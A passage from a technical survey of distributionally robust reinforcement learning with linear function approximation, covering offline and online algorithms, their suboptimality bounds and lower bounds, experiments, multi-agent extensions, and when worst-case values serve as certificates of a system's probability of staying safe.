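Pessimism reduces the amount of data needed. A larger ρ makes the robust values of all states more alike, so the algorithm has less to learn.

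The gain mostly disappears for the safety encoding. The only reward is 1 at the end, so values lie between 0 and 1 and every variance is at most 1/4. VA-DRPVI replaces variance estimates below 1 with 1, so all episodes get the same weight. The smaller penalty coefficient would still be valid, but it would follow directly from the bound on values.

A small gap can also mean little in a long safety problem. With ρ = 0.05 and H = 100, the robust safety probability is at most about 0.006, as noted earlier, so even the worst policy has a gap no larger than that.

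### A limit for every algorithm

Liu and Xu also prove a lower bound, which applies to any method of learning from the record. For each radius up to ¾ and for large K, they construct a family of problems and a way of collecting data such that, whatever the method, its gap on some member of the family is at least d^{3/2}H/(128√K). In these problems, this is a constant fraction of the coverage term in VA-DRPVI's upper bound,

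max_{P ∈ U} Σ_h E_{π*,P}[Σ_i φ_i √((Σ*⁻¹)_ii)],

where Σ* is the matrix Λ with inverse-variance weights. The upper bound is this term multiplied by about √d, so the two bounds differ by a factor of √d. The lower bound grows faster in d than the dH in the table because the record in these problems covers some directions poorly, with κ no larger than about 1/d³.

Each problem in the family has two states. The first gives a reward and the second, the worst state, gives none. Under the nominal model, the process never leaves the state where it starts. An action is a string of d bits, and for each bit and step a hidden sign determines whether switching the bit on raises or lowers the reward. The learner has to infer these dH signs from rewards with normal noise. Liu and Xu make the effect of each sign so small that no test can reliably distinguish two problems that differ in only one sign. The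 uncertainty set changes only the first step, where the adversary sends the process to the worst state with probability ρ. This introduces a factor of 1 − ρ in the lower bound.

The lower-bound construction does not test the specifically robust part of the problem, which is learning the factors and their worst cases. All members of the family have the same transition model and differ only in their rewards, so the bound reflects only the data needed to learn rewards. DRPVI and VA-DRPVI take the rewards as known and would have nothing to learn here. Estimating noisy rewards would take one more regression on the same features, which would probably not change the order of the upper bound.

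The lower bound also does not show that the sum over features is necessary. In a typical member of the family, where about half of the signs are positive, the ordinary quantity √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about 0.7 times the sum, so an upper bound using the ordinary quantity would match the lower bound just as well. The maximum over models also plays no role, because the nominal model attains it. Liu and Xu conclude that a good robust policy requires coverage over the whole uncertainty set, and that learning may be harder than in ordinary linear MDPs. Both claims are plausible, but proving them would require instances where the data leave the factors uncertain and a perturbed model leads to poorly covered features.

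It is also unknown whether the factor min(1/ρ, H) is necessary. The lower bound doesn't contain it, because values hardly vary from state to state in these instances. Some evidence from other settings suggests that the upper bound is too high. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports that for per-pair TV sets, the optimal number of samples grows linearly with min(1/ρ, H), where H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of a discounted problem. The number of episodes for VA-DRPVI grows with the square of this factor. The per-pair result assumes a simulator that can sample any state-action pair, so the comparison is only suggestive.

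### What the record must cover

The bound on the gap requires the record to cover the features that the best robust policy uses, under every model in the set. Wang and colleagues express this as a condition on C. Let A be the average of φφᵀ in the data at a given step. Then for every feature i, step and model P in the set,

min(E_{π*,P}[φ_i²], 1/d) · (A⁻¹)_ii ≤ C/d.

The first factor is large if the best policy often uses feature i under P, and the second is large if the data determine factor i poorly. The cap at 1/d limits how much a heavily used feature can increase the amount of data needed, which is one reason DROP needs less data than the method of Blanchet and colleagues.

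For example, suppose light shifts never cause wear in the nominal model and the operator has always run the machine slowly. The record then contains only good machines and light shifts. A TV set of radius 0.05 still includes models in which a good machine has a 5% chance of becoming worn after each shift, and a worn machine has a 40% chance of a heavy shift even when it runs slowly. The best robust policy would therefore depend on the heavy-shift factor, about which the record contains no information. The corresponding KL set excludes such wear.

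Nobody can check the condition on C directly, because it depends on π*, which the planner is trying to find, and on how often π* uses each feature in models that did not generate the data. Those models are centred on a nominal model that is also unknown.

A planner can partly check a stronger condition. Because the weights sum to one, the penalty at any pair is at most β times the largest √((Λ⁻¹)_ii). Λ is known, so the planner can compute this number and get a single bound on the gap for all models. In the machine example, the planner would see immediately that the heavy-shift factor is missing. The calculation still relies on the feature map in states that the record may never contain. If a worn machine under a perturbed model does not behave like any mixture of the known factors, the planner cannot detect this from the record.

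Liu and Xu's coverage assumption implies that the nominal and perturbed models have the same states and actions, and that the behaviour policy can reach all the relevant information in the nominal model. They conjecture that if a perturbed model leads to entirely new states, a policy learned from nominal data could be arbitrarily bad.

### Experiments with a known shift

Liu and Xu tested DRPVI and VA-DRPVI on a simulated problem with five states, 16 actions and three steps. Two of the states are absorbing, a fail state with reward 0 and a goal state with reward 1. The dataset was 100 episodes collected by a policy that chose actions at random. They compared both algorithms with PEVI, a non-robust algorithm that also subtracts a pessimism penalty. The test environments changed the transitions out of the start state by increasing amounts, and they repeated the test for three values of a parameter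 that sets how strongly the actions affect the outcome.

Both robust algorithms were more robust than PEVI to the changes, and VA-DRPVI did slightly better than DRPVI in most settings. However, the uncertainty set had a radius of 0.5 for one factor at the first step and zero everywhere else, and the test environments changed only the first step. The result therefore supports robust planning when the designer knows where the shift will occur, but it is less informative about sets that have to allow for changes anywhere.

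The experiments also do not test the bounds. Liu and Xu kept the number of episodes K at 100 and did not vary the number of features, so the results do not show how the gap depends on either. With three steps and at least four features, the DRPVI theorem would require more than 11 million episodes.

### KL balls and rare outcomes

Liu and Xu's KL bound for linear mixture sets has a factor exponential in H and relies on an assumption about the optimal β in the dual. They note that Blanchet and colleagues need a similar assumption for feature-rectangular KL sets. Related terms appear in results for per-pair and penalised sets, which Liu and Xu take as a sign that learning with KL sets is hard.

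The difficulty comes partly from rare outcomes. Suppose a state-action pair fails with nominal probability 0.002, and the dataset contains 500 visits to it. With probability 0.37, none of these visits ends in failure. Every distribution in a KL ball around the estimate then gives failure zero probability, whereas a KL ball of radius 0.05 around the true nominal model allows a failure probability of about 0.029. With a TV ball of the same radius, the estimated worst-case failure probability would be 0.05 and the true one 0.052, so missing the failures changes little.

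The newest bounds replace the exponential factor with one that depends on rare outcomes explicitly. Wang, Bastian and their co-authors study per-pair KL sets in discounted problems with a simulator. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. For radii below 1, the number of samples that suffices to find a policy within ε of the best is, apart from logarithmic factors,

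SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) · (1 + min(e^{ρ/p}, √ρ/p, 1/p) + √ρ/(1 − γ)).

When ρ is smaller than both p and (1 − γ)², the second bracket is a constant, so robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. At larger radii, the term with p can dominate. For example, if the rarest outcome has probability p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, √ρ/p is about 224.

The problem becomes simpler again when ρ is at least log(1/p), because the ball around each row then contains every distribution that puts all its mass on a single next state with positive nominal probability. The worst case is a transition to the lowest-valued possible next state, so the learner only has to discover which next states are possible. This takes about SA/p samples, whatever the required accuracy.

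These bounds assume independent draws from each state-action pair's distribution. With a feature-rectangular set, the offline data are draws from mixtures of factors, with weights that depend on the behaviour policy, and a regression has to separate the factors. Extending the newer analysis to this setting would require bounding how much the regression's error affects the KL dual for each factor's rarest outcomes, even when only a few episodes put much weight on that factor.

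## Can a robust policy be learned by acting in the training environment?

An online learner gathers its own data. In each of K episodes it picks a policy, runs it in the nominal model, which here is the training environment, and uses the outcome to choose the next policy. The usual score is the average suboptimality gap,

(1/K) Σ_k [V*_1(s_1) − V_1^{π_k}(s_1)],

where both values are robust values. The episodes therefore come from the nominal model, but the score depends on the worst model in the set. With TV balls, no algorithm can drive this gap to zero in general. If there is a fail state and the data can separate the factors, some algorithms have a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

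### States that training never shows

In a robust MDP, a state that no policy can reach in the training environment can still affect values, because the worst-case model may lead there. In an ordinary MDP, such a state has no effect on any value, so the learner can ignore it.

Suppose a machine earns 1 for each shift it runs and 0 for each shift it is stopped. In the nominal model, a running machine never stops. A stopped machine has two repair procedures, one that restarts it in time for the next shift and one that does nothing. The operator doesn't know which one works and can't find out in training. A TV ball of radius 0.05 allows the machine to stop with probability 0.05 after each shift, so the robust value depends on the repair. Over ten shifts it is 9.55 with the right procedure and 8.03 with the wrong one. Tossing a fair coin at every repair gives 9.23 whichever procedure works, which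 is 0.32 less than the right procedure gives, and more training episodes don't reduce that difference.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, proved that this obstacle is general. For per-pair TV sets, they construct problems in which every algorithm has a total gap of at least order ρHK on some instance, so the average gap stays at order ρH however large K is. They call the cause the curse of support shift. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, extended this result to feature-rectangular sets by choosing suitable features. In the machine example, the result carries over if each repair procedure has its own factor.

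The difficulty comes from having to act in the training environment. The learner could answer the repair question with a few draws from a simulator that can start from any state, or with a dataset that happened to include stopped machines.

States that are merely rare in training cause nearly the same trouble. If the machine stopped with probability one in a million per shift, the operator would see about one stop in 100,000 episodes. KL balls exclude next states with nominal probability zero, but they don't avoid this problem. A KL ball of radius 0.05 allows that one-in-a-million probability to rise to about 0.6%. In 2022, Dong and colleagues claimed a total gap of order √K for TV sets when every next state has positive probability in training, but Lu and colleagues report an essential flaw in the proof.

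### What a fail state changes

If the example also includes a fail state, a scrapped machine that never earns anything again, the worst-case model can assign its 5% probability to that state because no other state is worse. The robust value of a running machine is then 8.03 whichever procedure the operator uses, so the repair question no longer affects it.

For any policy, the worst factors in a TV uncertainty set now move probability mass only to the fail state, so no other state becomes more likely than it was in training. The policy can therefore reach every ordinary state that affects its robust value by acting in the training environment.

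Lu and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the lowest optimal robust value over all states is zero. Under this condition, their algorithm for per-pair TV sets finds a policy within ε of the best in about min(H, 1/ρ)·H²SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The safety encoding always meets the condition because the probability of staying safe from the fail state is zero.

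The assumption restricts which worst case the learner must prepare for, not what happens after deployment. If the real machine stops 5% of the time and is never scrapped, an operator who learned the wrong repair procedure still earns the guaranteed 8.03, but the right procedure would have earned 9.55.

### DR-LSVI-UCB

Liu and Xu's DR-LSVI-UCB was the first algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee for online learning with linear models. It assumes TV balls, known features and rewards, and a fail state. Before each episode, it runs DRPVI's backward pass on all the data collected so far, but adds the term β Σ_i φ_i(s,a) √((Λ⁻¹)_ii) to the estimated Q-function instead of subtracting it.

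This term is an exploration bonus. An action whose features are rare in the data gets a high estimate, so the algorithm tries it, and the new data reduce the bonus. The coefficient β is of order dH, a factor of √d larger than in DRPVI.

The algorithm also sets the estimate at the fail state to zero, because the simplified TV dual requires the value there to be zero and the bonus would otherwise make it positive.

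With high probability the estimate is never below the best robust value, so the gap of each policy is at most the estimate minus the policy's own robust value. This difference accumulates at most twice the bonus at each step, along the trajectories of the policy's worst model. The worst model visits every ordinary state-action pair no more often than the nominal model does, and there is no bonus at fail. The bonuses along the training trajectories therefore bound the gap. With probability at least 1 − p, the average gap is at most

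√(2H³ log(3/p)/K) + (2β/K) Σ_k Σ_h Σ_i φ_i √((Λ⁻¹)_ii),

where φ and Λ take their values at the pair visited in step h of episode k. Liu and Xu point out that the learner can calculate this sum from its own data. Turning it into a number for the gap also requires the constant in β, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

### Separating the factors

In ordinary linear MDPs, a standard lemma shows that the sum of the bonuses over K episodes grows only like √K. The lemma doesn't apply to the sum over features that arises with feature-rectangular sets. A better proof can't fix this in general, because some of these problems are impossible to learn even with a fail state.

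Suppose an episode has one decision, and one of the actions has weight ½ on each of two factors. In training, this action leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0.2. Two nominal models are consistent with these probabilities. In the first, factor 1 always leads to the better state and factor 2 to the worse one. In the second, each factor leads to either state with probability ½. With a TV radius of 0.3, the robust value of the action is 0.42 in the first model, as in the earlier example, and 0.30 in the second. If a second action has its own factor and a robust value of 0.36, the best choice depends on which model is true, but episodes have the same distribution under both models. Whatever the learner does, its expected gap is therefore at least 0.03 in one of them.

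A per-pair set doesn't have this problem, because its worst case depends only on the row, which the learner can estimate. The feature-rectangular worst case depends on how the row splits into factors. The learner can't determine that split from data that contain only the weights (½, ½), so the sum of the bonus terms (without β) settles near 0.71 instead of shrinking to zero.

Liu and Xu therefore assume that every policy explores every feature, meaning that at each step the average of φφᵀ under any policy has a smallest eigenvalue of at least κ. The average gap is then of order dH²/(κ√K). Since κ is at most 1/d, this is at best d²H²/√K. If each state-action pair has its own factor, the data separate the factors automatically, and Liu and Xu prove a gap of order H²(SA)^{3/2}/√K without this assumption.

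The condition is very strong because it must hold even for a policy that always takes the same action. If it holds, any policy collects adequate data and little exploration is needed. With one fixed starting state, a deterministic policy produces only one feature vector at the first step, so the condition fails whenever there is more than one feature. It also fails in the example of the machine that wears out, because running a good machine slowly gives no information about heavy shifts.

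### Two experiments

Liu and Xu compared DR-LSVI-UCB with its non-robust counterpart, LSVI-UCB. They first used a simulated problem like the one in their offline experiments, where both the uncertainty set and the test environments changed only the first step. LSVI-UCB earned more than DR-LSVI-UCB when the change was small and much less when it was moderate or large. The exploration condition doesn't hold here because every episode starts in the same state, so the result is evidence of how the algorithm performs but doesn't test the √(H⁴d⁴/K) rate.

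The second test was an American put option, which the holder may exercise at any of ten steps for a payoff of 100 minus the price, if that is positive. The price starts between 95 and 105 and rises or falls by 2% at each step. The probability of a rise was 0.5 in training and between 0.15 and 0.85 in the tests. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the robust policies earned steadier rewards across the tests. They also beat LSVI-UCB when the price was much more likely to rise than in training, which is bad for the holder.

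Early exercise probably explains this steadiness. Once the option is exercised, the process moves to an exit state with no further reward, which acts as a fail state. The worst model can therefore end the option without a payoff with probability ρ at each step. At ρ = 0.3, an option held for nine more steps would survive with probability 0.04, so waiting looks bad. A policy that exercises early depends less on where the price goes. The theorem does not cover this test either, because one feature is the payoff, which can exceed 1, so the weights do not sum to one.

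### Tighter bounds and fewer policy changes

Liu and colleagues improved the rate with an algorithm called We-DRIVE-U. Like VA-DRPVI, it weights each episode by the inverse of an estimated variance, but an online learner has no separate dataset from which to estimate the variances. We-DRIVE-U instead maintains an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the value and uses the distance between them to bound the error in its variance estimates. Under the same exploration condition, with κ a constant fraction of 1/d, the average gap is of order

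(dH·min(1/ρ, H) + H^{3/2})/√K + d¹⁵H¹³/K.

When d is at least H and K is extremely large, the bound reduces to dH·min(1/ρ, H)/√K. With 20 features and 10 steps, the last term of the full bound alone stays above 1 until about 3 × 10³² episodes, ignoring constants.

They also proved a lower bound of order d√H·min(1/ρ, H)/√K for any algorithm, for radii up to ¾, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √H. Unlike the offline lower bound, it contains the factor min(1/ρ, H), which also appears in the upper bound, so online learning does get easier as the radius grows. The claim that We-DRIVE-U is nearly optimal applies only to problems that meet the exploration condition. The lower-bound theorem does not include this condition, and without the condition, as in the two-factor example, the gap need not shrink at all.

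We-DRIVE-U also seldom changes its policy, which helps in practice if each new policy needs approval or testing before use. It repeats the backward pass only when the determinant of the weighted version of Λ has doubled at some step since the last update. With 20 features, 10 steps and a million episodes, it changes its policy at most about 5,300 times, while DR-LSVI-UCB may do so a million times.

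### Policies that stay near a reference

Both algorithms choose the action with the highest estimate in each state, which is hard when actions are continuous or numerous. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the maximum with a random choice. Their algorithm, DR-RPO, keeps the feature-rectangular TV set and subtracts a charge of 1/η times the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy π_ref. The best policy then has the form

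π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a)),

so a small η keeps it close to the reference, which could be a policy that people already consider safe. The charge depends only on the current state and leaves the worst case for each factor unchanged. The fail state also keeps the lowest value, because the new value of a state, (1/η) log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a)), is zero at fail and never negative elsewhere.

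Gu and colleagues prove an average gap of order d²H²/√K, the same as for DR-LSVI-UCB. They also treat the version that penalizes model deviations instead of limiting them to a ball. However, their objective is different. If the reference policy is uniform over A actions, the best policy for the new objective can fall short of the best robust value by up to (H/η) log A. With 16 actions and three steps, this shortfall is at most 0.083 when η = 100, but it can reach 0.83 out of a possible 3 when η = 10.

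### General function classes

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, do not assume a linear model. Their algorithm, RFL-φ, works with any class of candidate Q-functions, such as neural networks, and uses a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair. It keeps the candidates that fit the data under the robust recursion and follows the most optimistic one. A second function class supplies the dual variables for all pairs at once, which avoids a separate minimisation for each pair.

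The regret bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. Roughly, this is how many policies in a row can each reveal an error in the candidate functions that data from earlier policies did not. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states. It requires that applying the robust recursion to any candidate gives another function in the class. Linear functions always meet this requirement with feature-rectangular sets, but not necessarily with per-pair sets. The bound also assumes that the uncertainty set excludes next states that are impossible in training, which TV sets satisfy only under an additional assumption.

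They then specialise the result to feature-rectangular sets. The table compares the resulting rate with the others for TV balls. The last column gives the factor that multiplies 1/√K for d = 20, H = 10 and ρ = 0.5, without constants, logarithms or lower-order terms.

| Result | Average gap times √K | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DR-LSVI-UCB, Liu and Xu | d²H² | 40,000 |
| DR-RPO, Gu and colleagues | d²H² | 40,000 |
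| RFL-φ, Ghosh and colleagues | dH²·min(1/ρ, H) | 4,000 |
| We-DRIVE-U, Liu and colleagues | dH·min(1/ρ, H) | 400 |
| Lower bound, Liu and colleagues | d√H·min(1/ρ, H) | 126 |

Ghosh and colleagues don't list an exploration condition for the linear case, but the two-factor example shows that the rate cannot hold for every feature-rectangular model without one. They caution that their linear rates do not make every online linear problem learnable. A more serious problem is that the number of samples in their KL bound is proportional to ρ², so it goes to zero with the radius. At radius zero the task is ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs data, so the bound as stated cannot be correct for small radii.

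In tests on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, they trained a neural-network version with TV radii of 0.5 and 0.6. When they changed the pole to between a quarter and twice its original length, its reward stayed near 500, while the best non-robust method earned between about 330 and 480. The robust value can't explain this, because with a TV radius of 0.5, a reward of 1 per step and a fallen pole as the fail state, it is at most 2 for any policy. The large radius probably helps by making the policy concentrate on not falling in the next few steps. They also chose another training parameter separately for each kind of change, which may have favoured their method.

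### Q-learning from a single run

Q-learning updates an estimate of the Q-function after each observed transition, without estimating a transition model. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) studies a robust version for discounted problems, using chi-square uncertainty sets and one long run of the nominal model. The linearity comes from the approximation of the Q-function, so the method doesn't rely on a feature-rectangular set to make the worst case linear.

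One obstacle is that the chi-square dual contains the square root of an average, which a single transition cannot estimate without bias. The algorithm avoids this by rewriting the update target as an optimisation problem. For example, √m is the minimum over t > 0 of m/(2t) + t/2, which is linear in m for a fixed t, so single samples estimate it without bias. The other obstacle is that fitting a linear function after each robust update can enlarge errors that the update itself would have reduced, so the algorithm holds the target fixed during a block of updates before refreshing it.

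Mandal and colleagues bound the error relative to the optimal robust Q-function for every discount factor below 1. Earlier results with function approximation often required a small discount factor, which limits how far ahead the policy can plan. But if the uncertainty set is not feature-rectangular, the optimal robust Q-function may not be linear in the features, and more data cannot remove the resulting error.

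### Several agents

In a robust Markov game, several agents act at once, and each plans against the worst model in its own uncertainty set. The usual goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint random strategy that no agent can improve on by committing in advance to a different strategy of its own. The main added difficulty is the number of joint actions, which is 100,000 for five agents with ten actions each.

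Zheng and Lin (2025) extended online robust learning to games with linear models, using TV sets and assuming that the minimal value is zero. Their features describe joint actions, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) give each agent features for its own actions only. The nominal model must be linear in these features for any fixed strategies of the other agents, but the other models in the uncertainty set need not be, so Gai and Shi drop the feature-rectangular set. Their algorithm's total regret over T episodes is of order d·A_max·H²√T, where A_max is the largest number of actions available to any one agent.

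One algorithm doesn't need a fail state because its agents also collect data from perturbed models inside the uncertainty set. It uses pessimistic value estimates to approximate the worst model, then samples from that model. This changes the problem, so the hardness result no longer applies. The approach suits a simulator whose transition probabilities the designer can change, but not a learner that can act only in the nominal environment.

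*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) returns to data from the nominal model alone and allows general function classes. It uses per-pair sets and again excludes next states that are impossible in training. Its regret bound grows in proportion to √K, with a coefficient that measures how well small errors on the training data limit the errors in the values of new joint policies. The bound doesn't depend directly on the numbers of states and joint actions, but it does depend on the logarithm of the size of the function class. If the class can represent any function of the joint action, that logarithm grows with the number of joint actions, so the bound avoids exponential growth in the number of agents only for more restricted classes.

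## Is the worst-case value a valid bound on the probability of staying safe?

The worst-case value is a valid bound if the planner's estimate is no higher than the learned policy's robust value, and if the real system's transitions stay inside the uncertainty set. Write π̂ for the learned policy, V̂_1 for the penalised estimate that an offline algorithm such as DRPVI computes, and P for the transition model of the real system. The argument is then a chain of two inequalities:

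V̂_1(s) ≤ min_{P' ∈ U} V_1^{π̂,P'}(s) ≤ V_1^{π̂,P}(s).

Under the safety encoding, the right-hand end of the chain is the real probability of staying safe from state s, so V̂_1(s) is a lower bound on that probability if both inequalities hold. Statistics can justify the left inequality, but the right one is an assumption about the real system that data from the nominal model cannot test.

### From the estimate to the robust value

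The first inequality holds if the pessimism penalty Γ_h(s,a) is at least as large as the estimation error for every h, s and a. The proof works backwards from the final step, where the estimate and the robust value of π̂ both equal the known final reward.

If V̂_{h+1} is at most the robust value at step h+1 in every state, then its exact worst-case expectation is at most that of the robust value, because lower next values give a lower minimum. The estimated worst-case expectation minus Γ_h is at most the exact one, so Q̂_h is at most the robust Q-function of π̂, and V̂_h is at most the robust value of π̂. Clipping the estimate preserves this bound, since a robust value is never negative and the upper cap only lowers the estimate. The bound holds even though the algorithm chose π̂ using the same data, because the error bound covers all state-action pairs at once.

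Liu and Xu prove this inequality for DRPVI while deriving their bound on the suboptimality gap. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the nominal model is exactly linear in the known features and the number of episodes and the penalty coefficient β are at least the values given earlier. One step of the proof appears to treat the levels α_i as fixed in advance, although the algorithm chooses them from the data. An error bound that covers a fine grid of levels would probably fix this, with a slightly larger coefficient.

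Because the coefficient is explicit, we can calculate the certificate. In the machine example with TV balls of radius 0.05, the robust probability that a good machine survives two shifts is 0.8945. With 2.2 million episodes spread evenly over the three factors and 95% confidence, β is about 63 and the penalty is about 0.074 at each step, so the estimate is about 0.75. Safety values never exceed 1, so the proof would probably still work without the factor H in β, and dropping it would raise the estimate to about 0.82.

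With little data, the coefficient makes the certificate useless. In Liu and Xu's experiments, which used 100 episodes, the theoretical coefficient at 95% confidence gives a penalty of at least 8 at every state-action pair, while no value can exceed 3. DRPVI would therefore set every estimate to zero, which is a valid lower bound but is the same for every action.

The policies in the experiments must therefore come from a smaller coefficient. Liu and Xu call β a tuning parameter in a footnote and do not give its value when they describe the experiments. Tuning β is a reasonable way to get a good policy, but the proof then no longer shows that the estimate is below the robust value. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state and so favours actions whose values it has overestimated. The same problem arises when a theorem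 leaves a constant unspecified, since the user has to guess it.

Much of the theoretical penalty comes from the method of proof. Someone who wants only a certificate can split the episodes into H groups and use a separate group for the regression at each step. V̂_{h+1} is then independent of the data at step h, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of bounded quantities, applies to each regression coefficient directly. The search over α can use a fixed grid of G levels, because every level gives a valid lower bound in the TV dual. For safety values and ordinary least squares, this gives a coefficient of

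β = √(log(dHG/δ)/2).

With 10,000 levels, β is about 2.6 instead of 63. The machine's certificate is then about 0.886 from the same 2.2 million episodes, even though each regression uses only half of them.

Online learners such as DR-LSVI-UCB add an exploration bonus to their value estimates, so with high probability the estimates are at or above the best robust value and cannot serve as certificates.

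### What the real system must satisfy

The robust value of π̂ is a lower bound on its real value if each next-state distribution of the real system is a mixture of allowed factors with the known weights. To see this, let V_{h+1} be the robust value at the next step, and suppose that the real row of a pair (s,a) is Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i with every μ_i in its ball. Its expected next value satisfies

Σ_i φ_i(s,a) E_{μ_i}[V_{h+1}] ≥ Σ_i φ_i(s,a) z_{h,i},

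and the right-hand side is the number that the robust recursion uses. Repeating this from the last step to the first gives the bound.

The argument considers one state-action pair at a time, so the real model only needs to lie in the product version of the set, in which a factor can differ between pairs. The real model as a whole doesn't have to be linear in the features. With TV balls of positive radius, we can choose the rows so that the transition matrix has full rank, and then fewer factors than that rank cannot reproduce it.

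The real system doesn't have to be Markov for the bound to hold. Suppose a machine is hot after three heavy shifts in a row, and the state does not record the heat. The next-state distribution then depends on the past as well as on the current state and action. The bound still holds if, for every possible past, this distribution is a mixture of allowed factors, because the inequality above then applies after each past.

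The bound is valid if every real row lies in the uncertainty set, but this condition is not necessary. Rows for actions that π̂ never takes, or for states that it never reaches in the real system, have no effect. A real row may also lie far outside the set in a favourable direction without invalidating the bound.

Wrong weights can break the bound even if the factors don't move at all. Suppose a worn machine running slowly really has a heavy shift with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, so that slowing it down does not help, while the rest of the model is exactly right. The real row for slow running is then (0.34, 0.5, 0.16) for good, worn and failed. Over two shifts, the machine survives with probability

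0.34 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.76,

while the robust value is 0.8025. Increasing the amount of data would not reveal the mistake if the training environment had the assumed weights and only the real system differed.

A new cause of failure that affects only some state-action pairs can make the bound invalid in the same way. For example, if a seal that leaks only at high speed makes a good machine running fast fail with probability 0.2, the transition row for that pair is outside the TV set of radius 0.05, which allows a failure probability of at most 0.15.

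### When the rows are only nearly mixtures

In practice, the real rows are unlikely to be exact mixtures of the factors. Suppose that for every state-action pair and step, some row allowed by the uncertainty set is within TV distance ξ of the real row. Replacing the allowed row with the real one can lower the expected next value by at most ξ times the difference between the highest and lowest next values. Adding these losses over the steps gives

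V_1^{π̂,P}(s) ≥ min_{P' ∈ U} V_1^{π̂,P'}(s) − ξ Σ_h (max V_{h+1} − min V_{h+1}),

where V_{h+1} is the robust value of π̂. For the safety encoding each difference is at most 1, so the total loss is at most Hξ. If the set has TV balls and a fail state, it is at most ξ(1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ, which is smaller because the robust values shrink as more steps remain. When every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the differences can be as large as H − h, and the loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

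The loss matters in long safety problems. For a system that never fails under the nominal model, a TV radius of 0.0001 gives a robust safety probability of 0.990 over 100 steps. An error of ξ = 0.001 in each row lowers the guaranteed value to about 0.89. This is close to the worst that can happen, because a system whose true failure probability is 0.0011 per step survives 100 steps with probability 0.896.

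The bound can also be loose. In the example with the wrong weights, the nearest allowed row is 0.23 away, so the formula gives a bound of only about 0.35, while the real probability is 0.76. The formula assumes that all the misplaced probability goes from the best state to failure, but most of it goes from good to worn.

Increasing ρ by ξ does not always make up for this error. If a pair has weight φ_i on the only factor that leads to some state, moving ξ of the row's probability away from that state requires moving ξ/φ_i of the factor's probability. With KL balls, no finite increase in ρ is enough if the real row gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under all the pair's factors.

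Misspecification in the training environment also affects the estimate, because the expected capped values are not exactly linear in the features if the nominal rows are only within ξ of mixtures. For values between 0 and 1, this can shift the i-th regression coefficient by as much as ξ√K √((Λ⁻¹)_ii). The statistical error behind the penalty has the same form, with β in place of ξ√K, so adding ξ√K to β keeps the estimate below the robust value.

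Without that correction, more data eventually makes the certificate less reliable, because the penalty shrinks as K grows but the shift does not. In the machine example with ξ = 0.01, the largest possible shift equals DRPVI's whole penalty after about 45 million episodes. The user also has to supply ξ, and a value that is too small can be detected only at state-action pairs that the data cover.

Ma and colleagues also treat transitions that are not perfectly linear, but they measure performance by the suboptimality gap, so their guarantees limit only how much worse the learned policy is than the best robust policy. A certificate needs the deductions above, which apply to the value itself. The reported flaws in their proofs are another reason not to rely on these guarantees.

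### A small gap is not a certificate

The suboptimality gap is the difference between the robust values of the best policy and the learned policy, so it doesn't bound either value. For example, a gap of 0.02 could mean robust safety probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, or of 0.05 and 0.03.

A lower bound on the best robust value would turn the gap into a certificate. The natural lower bound is V̂_1, but that is already a certificate for the learned policy, so the gap adds nothing. In the machine example with 2.2 million episodes, DRPVI's theory gives a certificate of 0.75 and bounds the gap by about 0.30. If the uncertainty set is right, the machine stays safe with probability at least 0.75. The bound on the gap doesn't measure safety, because it would be the same if the heavy shifts were far more dangerous.

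A policy with a large gap can also have a useful certificate. If the operator always runs a good or worn machine fast, the robust probability of surviving two shifts from the good state is 0.7015. Running slowly gives 0.8945, so the gap is 0.193, but 0.7015 is still a valid lower bound for fast running. An operator who needs only a 70% chance of survival could accept this policy.

Nearly all the theorems described so far bound the gap, because it measures how well an algorithm learns. A regulator or operator deciding whether to run a system needs the worst-case value itself. Even a policy with a gap of zero may not be the safest one for the real system, because another policy may do better under that system's true model.

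### What a long horizon does to a TV certificate

Suppose a system never fails under the nominal model, whatever the policy does. With TV balls of radius ρ and a fail state, the worst-case model still moves probability ρ to failure at every step. All working states have the same value, so the robust safety probability is exactly

V_1 = (1 − ρ)^H.

For ρ = 0.01 and H = 100 this is 0.366. No policy and no amount of data can improve it.

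For systems that sometimes fail, the earlier upper limit of (1 − ρ)^H times the nominal safety probability can be very close to the robust value. In the machine example, the limit is 0.95² × 0.992 = 0.8953, and the robust value is 0.8945. The two would be equal if a good machine and a worn one had the same chance of surviving the remaining shifts.

A certificate of c over H steps therefore requires ρ to be at most 1 − c^{1/H}, or about log(1/c)/H. For c = 0.99 and H = 100, this limit is 0.0001005. The table shows the largest number of steps for which a system that never fails under the nominal model can reach a given certificate.

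| TV radius ρ | Certificate 0.99 | Certificate 0.9 | Certificate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 105 | 692 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1,053 | 6,931 |

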